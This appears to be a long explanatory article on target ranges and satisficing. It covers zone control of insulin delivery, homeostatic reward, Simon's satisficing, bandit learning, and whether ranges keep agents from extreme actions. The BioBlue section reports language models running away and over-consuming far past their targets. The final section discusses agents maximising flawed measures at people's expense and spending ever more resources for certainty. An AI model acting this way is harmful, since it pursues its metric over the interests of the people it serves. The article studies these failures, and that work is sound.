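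Stopping the iteration early is risky here. A room that starts 1.1 degrees too warm is still in the set after six rounds, but even with the air conditioning at full power its deviation grows to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.6, 4.2, 7.4 and 13.8 degrees. *Computing control invariant sets is easy* (2017) warns that the standard iteration may never end and that its intermediate sets are not invariant. A grid can cause the same kind of error. According to *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017), a common grid method generally includes some states outside the kernel, though their share falls as the grid gets finer.

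A cautious designer would rather have a set that is too small than one that is too large, since any controlled invariant set is safe to stay in. One way to get such a set is to enlarge a small one that is known to be safe. *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) gives another method, which starts with the whole region and works inwards. It always stops and returns an invariant set close to the largest one.

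Sometimes a breach is unlikely, but no plan can rule it out. The planner can then maximise the probability of staying in the band for a fixed time. It can use the same backward recursion as for a final total, except that any state outside the band gets probability 0. The chance of staying in the band can fall sharply as the task gets longer. If the agent has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the quantity within the band each day, independently of other days, its chance of doing so for a whole year is only about 2.6 per cent.

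### Zone control

Model predictive control is a common way to run a system without calculating the kernel. At each step, the controller uses a model to forecast the effects of different action sequences over the next few minutes or hours. It chooses the sequence that minimizes its objective function, carries out only the first action, and then measures and plans again.

The penalty usually depends on the distance from a single set-point. *Model Predictive Control (MPC) of an Artificial Pancreas with Data-Driven Learning* (2023) describes a controller for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies don't make enough insulin to control their blood glucose. The controller forecasts glucose over the next two hours and penalizes the squared distance between the forecast and a set-point of 110 mg/dL by day or 125 at night. It also penalizes departures from the patient's usual background dose of insulin.

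Zone control replaces the set-point with a band. For a forecast glucose level G, the penalty that Ozaslan, Deshpande and colleagues (2022), in *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy*, use is

[max(0, lower limit − G)]² + Q × [max(0, G − upper limit)]²,

where the weight Q depends on how fast glucose is changing and how much insulin is still active in the body. Suppose the forecasts are 85, 100 and 120 mg/dL. With a set-point of 110, the squared distances are 625, 100 and 100, so the controller tries hardest to correct the 85. With a zone of 80 to 110 and Q = 1, the penalties are 0, 0 and 100. Only the forecast of 120 gives the controller a reason to act.

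The penalty has the same shape as in interval goal programming, but it applies to every forecast moment, and in this form it discourages forecasts outside the zone without ruling them out. Suppose the forecast is 130, which is 20 above the zone, each unit of extra insulin lowers it by 10, and u extra units add a penalty of 100u². The controller then minimises (20 − 10u)² + 100u², which gives one unit and a forecast of 120. This is still 10 above the zone, but a full correction would make the total penalty higher. The controller plans again at the next measurement, but this doesn't guarantee that glucose stays in the zone.

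A controller that waits until its forecast leaves the band can also lose the ability to stay within it. If the room whose deviation doubles every hour is 0.9 degrees too warm, the air conditioning can still keep it within the band forever. But a zone controller that looks three hours ahead forecasts deviations of 1.8, 3.6 and 7.2 degrees if it does nothing. These are all acceptable, so it waits to save electricity. An hour later the deviation is 1.8 degrees, and the air conditioning is no longer strong enough to keep the room within the band.

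A longer forecast helps, but the usual remedy is to require the forecast to end somewhere the system can remain. *Interval Safety Layer Coupled With an Impulsive MPC for Artificial Pancreas* takes a similar approach to glucose control. Its controller chooses a resting point, a state that a constant dose would maintain, and plans to reach it by the end of the forecast. Such a point is a controlled invariant set with a single member. The controller's objective penalizes the resting point's distance from the target zone, so all resting points inside the zone score equally.

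### Blood glucose

A target band suits glucose well because both high and low levels are harmful. An artificial pancreas consists of a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that sets the dose. In *Zone Model Predictive Control*, Grosman, Dassau and colleagues (2010) presented zone control as a strategy to minimise episodes of both high and low glucose. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review, mentions another purpose of zone control, reducing the pump's activity and power use.

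Ozaslan and colleagues adapted an existing zone controller for pregnancy, when clinical guidelines set the glucose target at 63 to 140 mg/dL instead of the usual 70 to 180. They gave the controller a much narrower zone, 80 to 110 by day and 80 to 100 at night, which leaves a safety margin for errors in its model. Every five minutes, the controller forecasts glucose for the next 45 minutes. It can add insulin but can't remove it, and low glucose is a more urgent danger than high glucose, so it penalizes exceeding the background dose 65 times as heavily as falling short of it by the same amount. Separate limits cap each dose.

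This controller's objective function includes a term that penalises rising glucose even when the level is inside the zone. Ozaslan and colleagues explain that this term first appeared in an earlier version of the controller, to deal better with the rise after meals.

They tested the design on ten virtual adults in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The patients ate three meals a day with 40 grams of carbohydrate each, in 13 scenarios that ranged from ideal settings to badly wrong ones. The results, averaged over the scenarios, were:

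| Share of time | Existing zone controller | Pregnancy version |
|---|---|---|
| Between 63 and 140 mg/dL | 70.6% | 80.8% |
| Above 140 | 29.0% | 18.3% |
| Below 63 | 0.5% | 3.5% |

The new version met the guideline that less than 25 per cent of the time should be above the range, and the old one did not. The increase in low glucose was not statistically significant, but with ten patients it could still be real, and 3.5 per cent is close to the guideline's limit of 4. The narrower zone alone doesn't explain the improvement, because Ozaslan and colleagues also made the doses after meals and for high glucose more aggressive. The new version did consistently better than one with only the zone changed.

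Both of these controllers use zones, so the simulation can't show whether a zone is better than a set-point. *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the two for a controller that learns from rewards. With a reward based on a zone, glucose was in the target range 83.5 per cent of the time, more than with either of two established rewards based on a set-point. On a chart that grades control by the lowest and highest glucose levels, the zone reward had a small advantage, with 22.2 per cent of cases in the best category, against 21.3 and 20.0 per cent for the set-point rewards. But the zone's two limits gave its designers one more number to tune, and the rewards also differ in shape. A cleaner test would run the same controller with a zone and then with the zone's midpoint as a set-point, leaving everything else unchanged.

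Set-point controllers also work in daily use. The phone app CamAPS FX aims for 5.8 mmol/L (about 105 mg/dL) by default, and users can set a different target for each half hour of the day. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* (Ware, Bergford and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 8,604 of its users. Choosing a set-point involves a trade-off. In an analysis of five randomised trials, *Evaluating the Impact of Applying Personal Glucose Targets in a Closed-Loop System* found that targets of 7.0 to 7.5 mmol/L were associated with 10.8 percentage points less time in the range from 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L, but also 2.7 points less time below that range. Users chose these targets themselves, so part of the difference may come from who chose them. With a set-point, the designer has to settle this trade-off with a single number, while a zone lets the designer set the lower and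 upper limits separately.

### Homeostatic reward

A learning agent needs a reward, and if the reward is one point per apple eaten, more is always better. Homeostasis is the process by which an animal keeps quantities such as body temperature within narrow limits. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a theory of reward on it. The agent has a drive that grows with the distance between its internal state h and a set-point h*, and the reward for an action is the amount by which the action reduces the drive. In the form given by *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, with one internal quantity,

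D(h) = |h* − h|ⁿᐟᵐ

reward = D(h before) − D(h after),

where n and m set how steeply the drive grows. With n/m = 2, an animal that is six units short of salt has a drive of 36. Eating three units reduces the drive to 9 and earns a reward of 27. The next three units earn 9, and three more earn −9, because the animal now has too much.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking such rewards is equivalent to keeping the body stable. A short calculation shows how this can work. If Dₜ is the drive at step t and γ is a discount factor below 1, the discounted sum of all rewards is

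D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping all later drives as low as possible, with more weight on the near future. It can never earn more than D₀ in total, whereas an agent that earns a point per apple can always earn more by eating more.

Discounting is essential to this result. Without it, the rewards over a run add up to the initial drive minus the final drive, so an agent could starve for a month, recover on the last day and receive the same total as one that was comfortable throughout. The reward also has to be negative when the drive rises. Otherwise, the agent could keep earning reward forever by repeatedly leaving the set-point and returning to it.

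The drive can be 0 inside the band and grow with the distance outside it, like the range score of Ávila Pires and colleagues. The agent then receives no reward for moving within the band.

### Language models as controllers

Large language models now act as agents that manage resources over many steps, usually without a reward function or a calculated kernel. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether such models can hold a quantity in a band when they receive only text. They ran each task ten times on each of two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 100 steps per run.

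In the simplest band task, the model chooses how much to consume at each step, and random changes between −5 and +3 also affect its level. There is no penalty within 10 units of the target. Outside this band, the penalty is ten times the distance from the target. The model also gets a point for each unit consumed, but this never makes up for the penalty for going over the limit. For example, a unit that takes the level to 11 above the target earns 1 point and incurs a penalty of 110. A second task has two independent levels of this kind. At every step, the model receives the full history, with each reward listed separately.

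With one level to control, both models largely succeeded. With two, they sometimes drove one level far beyond its target, often after a long period of good control. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels in their bands until about step 42, then kept consuming the second resource and finished 227 units above the target. In another, it increased its consumption by about five units at a time, up to 325 in a single step, and finished almost 11,000 units above the target. By then it was earning a few hundred points for consumption and losing more than 100,000 in penalties. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku used almost only the amounts 0 and 7, regardless of what the level required.

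BioBlue also includes two tasks without a band. When the models had to balance two resources with diminishing returns, both models often put all their effort into one resource, even in some runs where the prompt included an instruction to balance the two. When they had to harvest a resource that regrows, GPT-4o mini tended to take too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku too much.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often each failure occurred. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the same experiments, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that the failures begin at different steps and affect different levels, so averages over runs would hide them. That is a good reason not to average the curves, but they could still have counted the runs that ended outside the band. Ten runs would give only a rough estimate, since even a model that succeeded in all ten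 could have a true failure rate of about one in four.

Chance alone can cause a breach, because the model can add to a level but never lower it, and a series of random increases can push the level out of the band. In the terms used for the tank, the kernel is empty if the planner has to allow for the worst case. In the run with the 0s and 7s, the model added 7 when the second level was only 1 below its target. Random changes then pushed the level from 9 to 15 above the target while the model added nothing. Because the model can't lower a level, it also can't recover quickly from a large mistake. With an average random change of −1 per step, the model would have to wait about 190 steps for a level 200 units too high to recover, almost twice the length of a run. But chance can't explain why a model consumes more and more when it should stop.

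The prompts are another possible cause. They include a reference to a range without penalties but not its width, and they end with an instruction to optimise for the best rewards. A model might interpret this as a request to consume as much as possible. However, the models rarely failed the one-level task, which has the same instruction and the same reward for consumption. The second level seems to matter, but the two tasks also differ in their random changes. These range from −7 to +5 in the published excerpts from the two-level task and are smaller in the one-level task.

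The experiments show that these two models could fail at a task that a one-line rule handles well: if the level is below the target, add the difference, and otherwise add nothing. The experiments don't show why, but Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may copy their own recent actions, fall back on maximisation when uncertain, or drift internally during long repetitive tasks. Running the models without the history would help test the first explanation, since they need only the current state to choose well. If a model still consumed more and more, it couldn't be copying its earlier actions.

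No replication with newer models appears to have been published, and both models are now several generations old. Pihlakas and colleagues point to related evidence from Vending-Bench, in which language models run a simulated vending machine business over very long runs. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong, and the failures showed no clear connection with when the model's context window filled up. But Vending-Bench tests whether a model can run a business coherently, which is a different skill from holding a quantity in a band.

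## How target ranges relate to satisficing

The word "satisficing" covers both a rule for ending a search and a standard that a result has to meet, so whether a target range is a form of satisficing depends on which part one means. Both parts come from a model Herbert Simon published in 1955, a year before he named the idea.

### Simon's model

When Simon wrote *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), economists assumed that a rational person compares all possible outcomes and picks the action with the best prospects. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or even could, when a choice is at all complex. He kept the economists' actions, outcomes and payoffs, but let the payoff take only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. Someone selling a house, for example, might count any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. Psychologists call the lowest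 satisfactory value an aspiration level.

Under Simon's rule, the chooser first looks for a set of satisfactory outcomes, then for an action whose possible outcomes all belong to that set. If a household wants two or three apples, walking to the market and buying three satisfies the rule. Taking the bus and buying three doesn't, because the bus sometimes doesn't arrive. The expected total of 2 is in the range, but the rule requires the actual total to be in the range in every possible run.

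This can save a lot of calculation. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allows about 10²⁴ variations. By searching only for moves that lead to clearly won positions, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two positions he tried. A player who searches this way only has to recognize when a position has become a win, a draw or a loss, rather than grade every position.

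With several goals, Simon keeps the payoff as a list of numbers, V₁, V₂ and so on, and calls an outcome satisfactory if every number reaches its own floor:

Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every i

A person comparing jobs can set one minimum for salary and another for climate without deciding how much sunshine is worth a thousand dollars. The classical theory, by contrast, "does not tolerate the incomparability of oranges and apples", as Simon remarks. His minimums define a target set with lower limits and no upper ones. He uses the same method for groups, with a minimum for each member's payoff, and for uncertainty, with a minimum for the payoff in each possible case.

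The model so far may leave the chooser with many acceptable actions or none, so Simon adds two rules. People often examine options one at a time and take the first satisfactory one. Their aspiration level also rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, which reduces the number of acceptable options when there are many and eventually makes some option acceptable when there are none. A chooser who finds nothing acceptable can also keep the same level and consider more options, which Simon regards as a matter of persistence.

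### A rule for stopping and a standard for outcomes

A person can use a threshold to stop searching and still want as much as possible. In an appendix, Simon works out the acceptance price that gives a house seller the highest expected sale price. On each day, this acceptance price equals the amount the seller can expect to get by waiting.

Suppose a seller has three days and receives one offer a day, which is equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000. On the last day she has to take whatever she is offered, which averages $15,000, so on the second day she should accept any offer of at least $15,000. If she rejects the first offer, she can therefore expect (15,000 + 15,000 + 20,000)/3, or about $16,700, so on the first day she should accept only $20,000. She takes the first offer that is good enough, as a satisficer would, but she sets the threshold for each day by maximising her expected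 price.

Simon notes that this calculation requires the probabilities of all later offers. A seller who doesn't know them can start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in, without calculating anything.

Landgren, Langendorf and Burgess (2026) study a similar threshold in *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life*. Their agent tries to maximise its total reward over a limited number of periods. In each period it either keeps its current strategy, whose reward it knows, or tries a new one. An agent that is always satisfied gets the average reward, and so does one that is never satisfied, because it keeps drawing at random until time runs out. Landgren and colleagues prove that the best threshold is finite but above the average, and that it rises with the time available. With normally distributed rewards and 100 periods, it is about 1.6 standard deviations above the average,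 so the agent should hold out for a reward better than about 95 per cent of those on offer. Aiming too high reduces the total reward more than aiming too low by the same amount.

Like Simon's satisficer, a planner with a target range accepts an outcome that is good enough, even if it could expect a higher total. Simon's satisficer avoids exhaustive calculation by stopping its search once it finds an acceptable option. The planner does this kind of calculation before it acts, to find the highest and lowest expected totals.

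A designer could combine target ranges with satisficing when the model is too large for the backward calculation. The agent would examine one plan at a time and carry out the first whose expected total falls in the range. This would save computation, but the search order would determine how the agent behaves. If the agent began with the most drastic plans, it would stop at a drastic one. Simon admits that he has no theory of the order in which people examine their options. The designer of an artificial agent has to choose that order, and it deserves as much care as any other selection criterion.

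### "At least" and "between"

An instruction to average at least e is a target range whose upper end is the highest feasible value. On the shopping trip, "at least one apple" means 1 to 6 apples. The maximising policy therefore satisfies every feasible instruction of this kind, but it always overshoots a range that ends below the highest feasible value.

Simon's examples all set minimums, but his model also allows two-sided ranges, as long as the goal concerns the actual result. For example, a household can label two and three apples as satisfactory and six as unsatisfactory. It can also treat the number of apples and the negative of that number as two payoffs, which must be at least 2 and at least −3, respectively. A two-sided range is an unusual case of Simon's model because more of the quantity can make an outcome unsatisfactory.

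Dima and colleagues point out that their planner can start with an "at least" goal and end up with a two-sided one, because it may shrink the target range as it plans. Suppose the household asks for at least one apple, so that the range is 1 to 6, and the agent would like to take the bus. The bus has a feasible range of 2 to 4, so the agent shrinks its own range to match. If the bus arrives, the agent centers a range of the same width on 4.5, the middle of the market's range, which gives 3.5 to 5.5. Buying six apples for certain is now unacceptable. The agent may buy six with any probability from 1/6 to 5/6 and otherwise has to buy three.

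The outcome depends on the first action and on the shrinking schedule:

| First action | Range at the market | May the agent always buy six? |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | 3.5 to 5.5 | No |
| Walk, with the width halved by the schedule | 3 to 5.5 | No |
| Walk, without a schedule | 3 to 6 | Yes |

In the last row, the agent can still follow the maximising policy. It could also follow it after taking the bus if it rescaled the whole range, as Heitzig's procedure does, because it would then reach the market with a range of 3 to 6.

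The planner added the new upper limits, which were not part of the original goal of "at least one" apple. Taking the bus and always buying six averages four apples, which meets that goal. The planner rules this policy out only because of how it passes the range from one step to the next. A designer who wants to exclude the maximising policy should therefore set an upper limit instead of relying on the planner to produce one.

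### Targets and expected utility

In the standard theory of choice under risk, a person assigns each outcome a number called its utility. They then rank actions by expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The goal of having the actual result fall in a range fits this theory easily. If outcomes have utility 1 inside the range and 0 outside it, an action's expected utility is its probability of success.

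The connection also runs the other way. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, show that one can describe a person who maximises expected utility as someone who maximises the probability of reaching an uncertain target. They assume that utility never falls as the outcome improves. After rescaling to run from 0 to 1, the utility of an outcome x then behaves like the probability that a random target V is no higher than x:

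U(x) = Pr(V ≤ x)

Suppose a household expects guests and will need one apple with probability 1/2, three with probability 1/4 and six with probability 1/4. An empty bag is never enough, three apples are enough with probability 3/4, and six are always enough. Walking to buy three succeeds with probability 3/4, taking the bus to buy six with probability 2/3, and tossing a coin between staying in and walking to buy six with probability 1/2. Someone with utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 for zero, three and six apples would rank these plans the same way.

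This is a simple explanation of risk aversion. The household prefers three apples for certain to the coin toss, although both average three, because it will probably need only a few. If it knew it needed five, three apples would be useless and it would prefer the coin toss.

Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, extend the result to Leonard Savage's axioms, in which the probabilities are the person's own. An observer could not tell from a person's choices whether that person was maximising expected utility or the chance of meeting an uncertain target. Bordley and LiCalzi recommend describing decisions in terms of targets because people find it easier to judge how likely an amount is to be enough than to assign it a utility.

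The translation back into utilities works only if the target is independent of the outcome. If heavy rain delays the bus and keeps the guests at home, the household can still calculate its chance of having enough apples, but it can no longer assign a fixed utility to each number of apples.

Bordley and LiCalzi keep what they call the optimising principle, so their agent compares all its actions and takes the one most likely to succeed. Despite the vocabulary of targets, this isn't satisficing in Simon's sense. An agent that stopped at the first action with at least a 75 per cent chance of success would be closer to Simon.

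The targets in this theory are also floors. To cover a range, the household can rank outcomes by preference instead of by number, so that three apples come above six. Castagnoli and Li Calzi allow for any set of prizes ranked in this way. Another way is to make both limits uncertain. If L is the lower limit and H the upper one, and L never exceeds H, the utility of x is

Pr(L ≤ x) − Pr(H < x).

Suppose the household is sure that it needs at least two apples and thinks its upper limit is equally likely to be three or six. Then three apples have a utility of 1 and six have a utility of 1/2.

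When there are several quantities, the equivalence does not always hold. *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility* shows that some utility functions for several attributes cannot be expressed in terms of targets, although certain well-known classes can. *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets* compares goals with several targets to the ways a machine can fail. A household that needs both enough apples and a low enough price is like a machine that stops when any part breaks, while one that would be content with either is like a machine with a backup.

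### Ranges for the average break the independence axiom

A goal that the average should lie in a range doesn't fit expected utility theory. If the range is 2 to 3, staying in (average 0) and walking to buy six (average 6) are both unacceptable, but tossing a coin to choose between them is acceptable because it averages 3.

This violates the independence axiom. If a person prefers plan X to plan Y, the axiom requires that person also to prefer a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, whatever Z is. The reasoning is that the tosses differ only when they lead to X or Y, and the person has already said which of those is better. Now let X be three apples, Y no apples and Z six apples:

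| Plan | Average | Between 2 and 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Three apples for certain | 3 | Yes |
| No apples for certain | 0 | No |
| Coin toss between three and six | 4.5 | No |
| Coin toss between none and six | 3 | Yes |

The household accepts X and rejects Y, but when it mixes each with Z, its verdict reverses.

The upper limit that excludes the maximising policy also makes the goal incompatible with expected utility, and ranking plans more finely than acceptable or unacceptable would not help. Suppose the household had a utility function and accepted every plan whose expected utility reached a cutoff. For the range 2 to 3, no apples and six apples would both have to fall below the cutoff. The expected utility of the coin toss between them is the average of their utilities, so it would fall below the cutoff too, yet the household accepts the coin toss. The goal "an average of at least two apples"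 has no upper limit and avoids this problem, because the utility can be the number of apples and the cutoff 2.

The household can still rank plans consistently in other respects, for example by scoring each plan on how far its average lies from the range. As Castagnoli and Li Calzi explain, any complete, transitive and continuous ranking of gambles has some numerical score. The ranking must also satisfy the independence axiom for that score to be an expected utility.

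Giving up independence matters in practice for an agent that decides in stages. Suppose the coin comes up "walk" and the agent arrives at the market intending to buy six apples. If it then judges its options afresh by the household's range, six apples are too many, so it buys three. An agent that always reconsiders this way averages only 1.5 apples, which is below the range. An agent with a running target avoids this, but only because it judges an action at the market partly by what might have happened on the way there.

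Someone who accepts the independence axiom will consider this a mistake, since a failed bus trip that didn't happen has no effect on how many apples are in the bowl. The best defence is that the average usually represents an actual total over many trips, such as a year's apples. A utility of 1 for a good year and 0 for a bad one satisfies the axiom.

But that utility also distinguishes between plans with the same expected total. Staying in one week in six and buying three apples in the others almost always gives a yearly average between 2 and 3. The lottery between six apples and none has the same expected total of 2.5, but its yearly average is in that range in only about four years out of five. A household that justifies its goal by the long-run average should therefore prefer the steadier plan, but the range for the expected total gives the agent no reason to prefer it.

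### Choosing less than the best

Philosophers have argued about whether anyone should settle for less when a better option has no added drawbacks. In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), Michael Slote defends people who do. One of his examples is an office worker who would enjoy a free snack but declines it because he is content as he is. Slote considers this moderation rational in itself, rather than as a way to save effort or stay healthy.

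Philip Pettit objected to Slote's view in 1984. He accepted that it makes sense to settle for a good enough option when searching further would take a lot of time, effort or money. But he argued that a person who can see two options and thinks one is better has a reason to take that one and, in their own judgment, no reason to take the other. In *Satisficing and Optimality* (1998), Michael Byron similarly argues that satisficing is rational when it serves a wider aim of doing well, and not when it replaces that aim. In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), Ben Bradley examines the moral theory that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. He finds that every version of the theory permits people to go out of their way to prevent a better outcome, as long as the one they bring about is good enough.

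Pettit's objection doesn't apply to a target range if the metric doesn't measure value, and an evaluation metric doesn't have to. An agent that brings home three apples when it could have brought six hasn't chosen a worse option if the household has no use for more than three. If utility is 1 inside the range and 0 outside it, three apples give the maximum utility.

This reply doesn't cover every metric. If an agent distributes vaccines and the metric is the number of people protected, more is better up to the whole population, and an upper limit below that leaves people at risk. A designer can still defend the limit by arguing that an agent told to protect as many people as possible would do harm that the metric doesn't count. Byron could accept this argument, because the designer uses the range as a means to a better outcome overall. But the argument depends on the factual claim that agents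 with ranges do less harm.

Bradley's objection applies more strongly to two-sided ranges. Suppose a neighbour is about to bring the household six apples, and the metric counts every apple in the kitchen. An agent with the goal "at least two" can accept them all, but an agent with the range 2 to 3 has to turn some away or throw some out. A two-sided range can therefore require an agent to prevent a surplus, which satisficing only permits. The household would want this if extra apples would make a child ill, but if they are just more than it needs, the agent is wasting food. The designer could avoid this by counting only the apples the agent buys, so that the upper limit restricts its purchases without giving it a reason to interfere with the neighbour.

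### Learning with an aspiration level

Satisficing can also shorten the time an agent spends learning. Researchers usually study this in multi-armed bandits, where the agent learns about an option, or arm, only by trying it. The arms are like market stalls that only sometimes have good apples.

The usual measure of performance is regret, the total by which the chosen arms' expected rewards fall short of the best arm's. Regret keeps growing for any agent that settles on an arm that is good but not the best. Michel and Ortner therefore use a satisficing version that counts only shortfalls below a satisfaction level S. They prove that this regret can stay below a fixed bound, however long the agent plays, if some arm reaches S. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) describes their method, SAT-UCB, as choosing among the arms whose average reward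 so far reaches S. If there are none, SAT-UCB explores with a standard method that favours arms it knows little about.

Shinriki and colleagues analyse another rule, Risk-sensitive Satisficing (RS), which needs no separate method for exploring. It gives arm i the value

ρᵢ(r̄ᵢ − S),

where ρᵢ is the share of all trials spent on that arm and r̄ᵢ is its average reward so far. The agent always picks the arm with the highest value.

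Suppose the agent has made 80 of its 100 visits to stall A, where its success rate at finding good apples is 0.5, and 20 to stall B, where it is 0.4. If S is 0.45, the values are 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for A and 0.2 × (−0.05) = −0.01 for B, so the agent stays with A. If S is 0.6, the values are −0.08 and −0.04, so it switches to B. While it is dissatisfied, the agent prefers the stall it knows less about, even though that stall has the lower success rate. Shinriki and colleagues connect this with studies of foraging, in which animals that expect too little food tend to choose the more variable source. For a similar reason, a household that needs five apples would prefer a gamble on six to a certain three.

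Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved in earlier work that the total regret of RS stays finite if S lies between the expected rewards of the best and second-best arms. Only the best arm is satisfactory at such a level, so satisficing is then the same as optimising. To set S there, a designer would need to know roughly how good the two best arms are.

When no arm can reach the level, the agent never settles. Shinriki and colleagues explain this by rewriting the rule. Adding S to every arm's value doesn't change which is highest, and the result is

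(1 − ρᵢ)S + ρᵢr̄ᵢ.

This resembles a Bayesian estimate that initially assumes every arm is exactly as good as the goal. When the agent abandons an arm, that arm's share of trials falls and its estimate drifts back towards S. If S is 0.6 and one stall succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the drift does no harm, because an abandoned stall's estimate never rises above 0.6. If S is 1, an abandoned stall's estimate eventually exceeds the good stall's, and the agent tries the abandoned stall again.

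Each disappointing visit lowers a stall's value, so the agent keeps the values of all stalls about equal by visiting each in proportion to 1/(S − rᵢ), where S is the level and rᵢ is the stall's true success rate. If S is 1 and two stalls have success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the agent makes 80% of its visits to the better stall and 20% to the other. It averages 0.12 fewer successes per visit than if it always visited the better stall, and this loss continues for as long as it plays.

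Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight arms, drawing each arm's success rate at random between 0 and 1. With S at 1, regret grew linearly and almost identically for RS and Softsatisficing, a randomized version of RS. This is expected, since Softsatisficing picks each arm with probability proportional to 1/(S − r̄ᵢ).

They then let the level fall as evidence came in. For each arm other than the best so far, the agent calculates

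r̄_best + [τ/(1 − τ)] × (r̄_best − r̄ᵢ),

where τ shrinks towards 0 as the agent gathers evidence that arm i is worse. It takes the largest of these figures as a cap on S. If the best stall has a success rate of 0.8 and the other has succeeded once in five visits, the cap is about 0.81, and at that level the agent would spend less than 2 per cent of its visits on the worse stall. With this adjustment and a starting level of 1, RS had lower regret than SAT-UCB⁺, an improved version of Michel and Ortner's method. Shinriki and colleagues have no proof that the adjusted rule always keeps regret finite.

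Their simulations used only two levels, one that a single arm can reach and one that no arm can reach, and measured performance at both by ordinary regret. They don't show how RS performs when several arms are good enough and the agent could stop at the first one it finds, which is the case Simon had in mind.

The adjusted level can fall below its starting value but never rise above it, whereas Simon's aspiration level can rise or fall. A target range's level should not rise with success, because a shopper who starts with "at least two" and asks for more whenever the errand goes well will end up asking for six. When an agent sets its own level, the source of its information also matters. In the model of Landgren and colleagues, agents that compared themselves only with more successful peers overestimated what was available and earned substantially less.

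None of these learning methods sets an upper limit, and adding one would change the task. Suppose an agent has to average between 0.4 and 0.6 successes per visit, and the two stalls succeed at rates of 0.2 and 0.8. Neither stall meets the target alone, but alternating between them gives an average of 0.5. An agent looking for one satisfactory stall would search forever. To meet the target range, it has to learn which stalls to combine and how often to visit each.

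## Whether a target range keeps an agent from extreme actions

Designers can rarely write down everything they care about, so the measure they give an agent usually leaves something out. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent that has to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. An agent that should earn between 5 and 7 per cent has no reason to look for the most profitable trade, so it is less likely to make one that crashes the market. This argument for target ranges holds only if maximising a flawed measure leads to extreme actions and an agent with a range has no other reason to take them.

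### When a flawed measure does damage

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a strong version of the first claim. In their model, resources are limited and people care about several attributes of the world, but the agent's measure includes only some of them and rises whenever one of those increases. If the agent keeps improving its score until the world reaches a stable state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. For example, an agent with 12 euros that counts only apples spends all 12 on apples and none on bread.

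The theorem doesn't apply to a range of two to three apples, because a fourth apple doesn't improve the score. At a euro each, the agent needs at most three of its twelve euros, but the goal doesn't require it to bring the other nine home.

Members of the SatisfIA project built two small models to find out when such damage occurs. In the first, an agent divides a household's budget among several goods. If it spends a fraction fⱼ of the budget on good j, the household's utility is, apart from a constant,

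Σ cⱼ log fⱼ,

where cⱼ is the value of that good to the household. The best plan spends on each good in proportion to its value. The agent knows only estimates of the values and spends in proportion to those. In the project's example, the true values are 3 and 6, while the estimates are 0.2 and 1.2. If the goods are apples and bread, the losses are:

| Plan | Share for apples | Share for bread | Utility lost |
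|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Agent's plan | 1/7 | 6/7 | 1.03 |
| Equal split | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.51 |

An agent that ignored its estimates and split the money equally would lose only half as much. As the estimate for one good approaches zero, an agent that relies on its estimates spends almost nothing on that good, and its loss grows without limit.

But these estimates are unusually bad, so the project also simulated many households with random values and random errors, and ranked 1,000 random budgets by estimated and by true utility. When a typical error was a factor of about 2.7, the budgets with the highest estimates were also the best on average. When a typical error was a factor of about 20, true utility rose with estimated utility up to about the 95th percentile and then fell sharply, so an agent would do better to aim for the 95th percentile than for the top.

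In the second model, a person cares about five quantities and ranks 20 example states of the world, with some mistakes. The agent fits a utility function to the ranking and picks the best of 1,000 new states. In about a quarter of the simulations, its choice was among the worst fifth by the person's true utility. The project calls this worse than a random choice, which would be in the worst fifth 20% of the time. But with only 100 simulations, a difference of five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

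Neither model includes an agent with a target range. The first model indirectly supports using one if the errors are large and the range ends below the top few per cent. If the errors are small, the range only makes the household worse off. An alternative to a range is to give a maximiser correct beliefs about how far its measure can be trusted. According to the *AISC team report*, from a project at AI Safety Camp, such a maximiser wouldn't have this problem, because it would allow for the errors when it chose. But it is hard to give an agent correct beliefs about mistakes that its designers don't know they have made.

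### Spending more and more to be certain

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a limited goal does not limit what an agent does to achieve it. An agent that has to make a million paperclips can never be completely sure it has made them, so it can keep using resources to recount them, check its instruments and guard against ever less likely errors.

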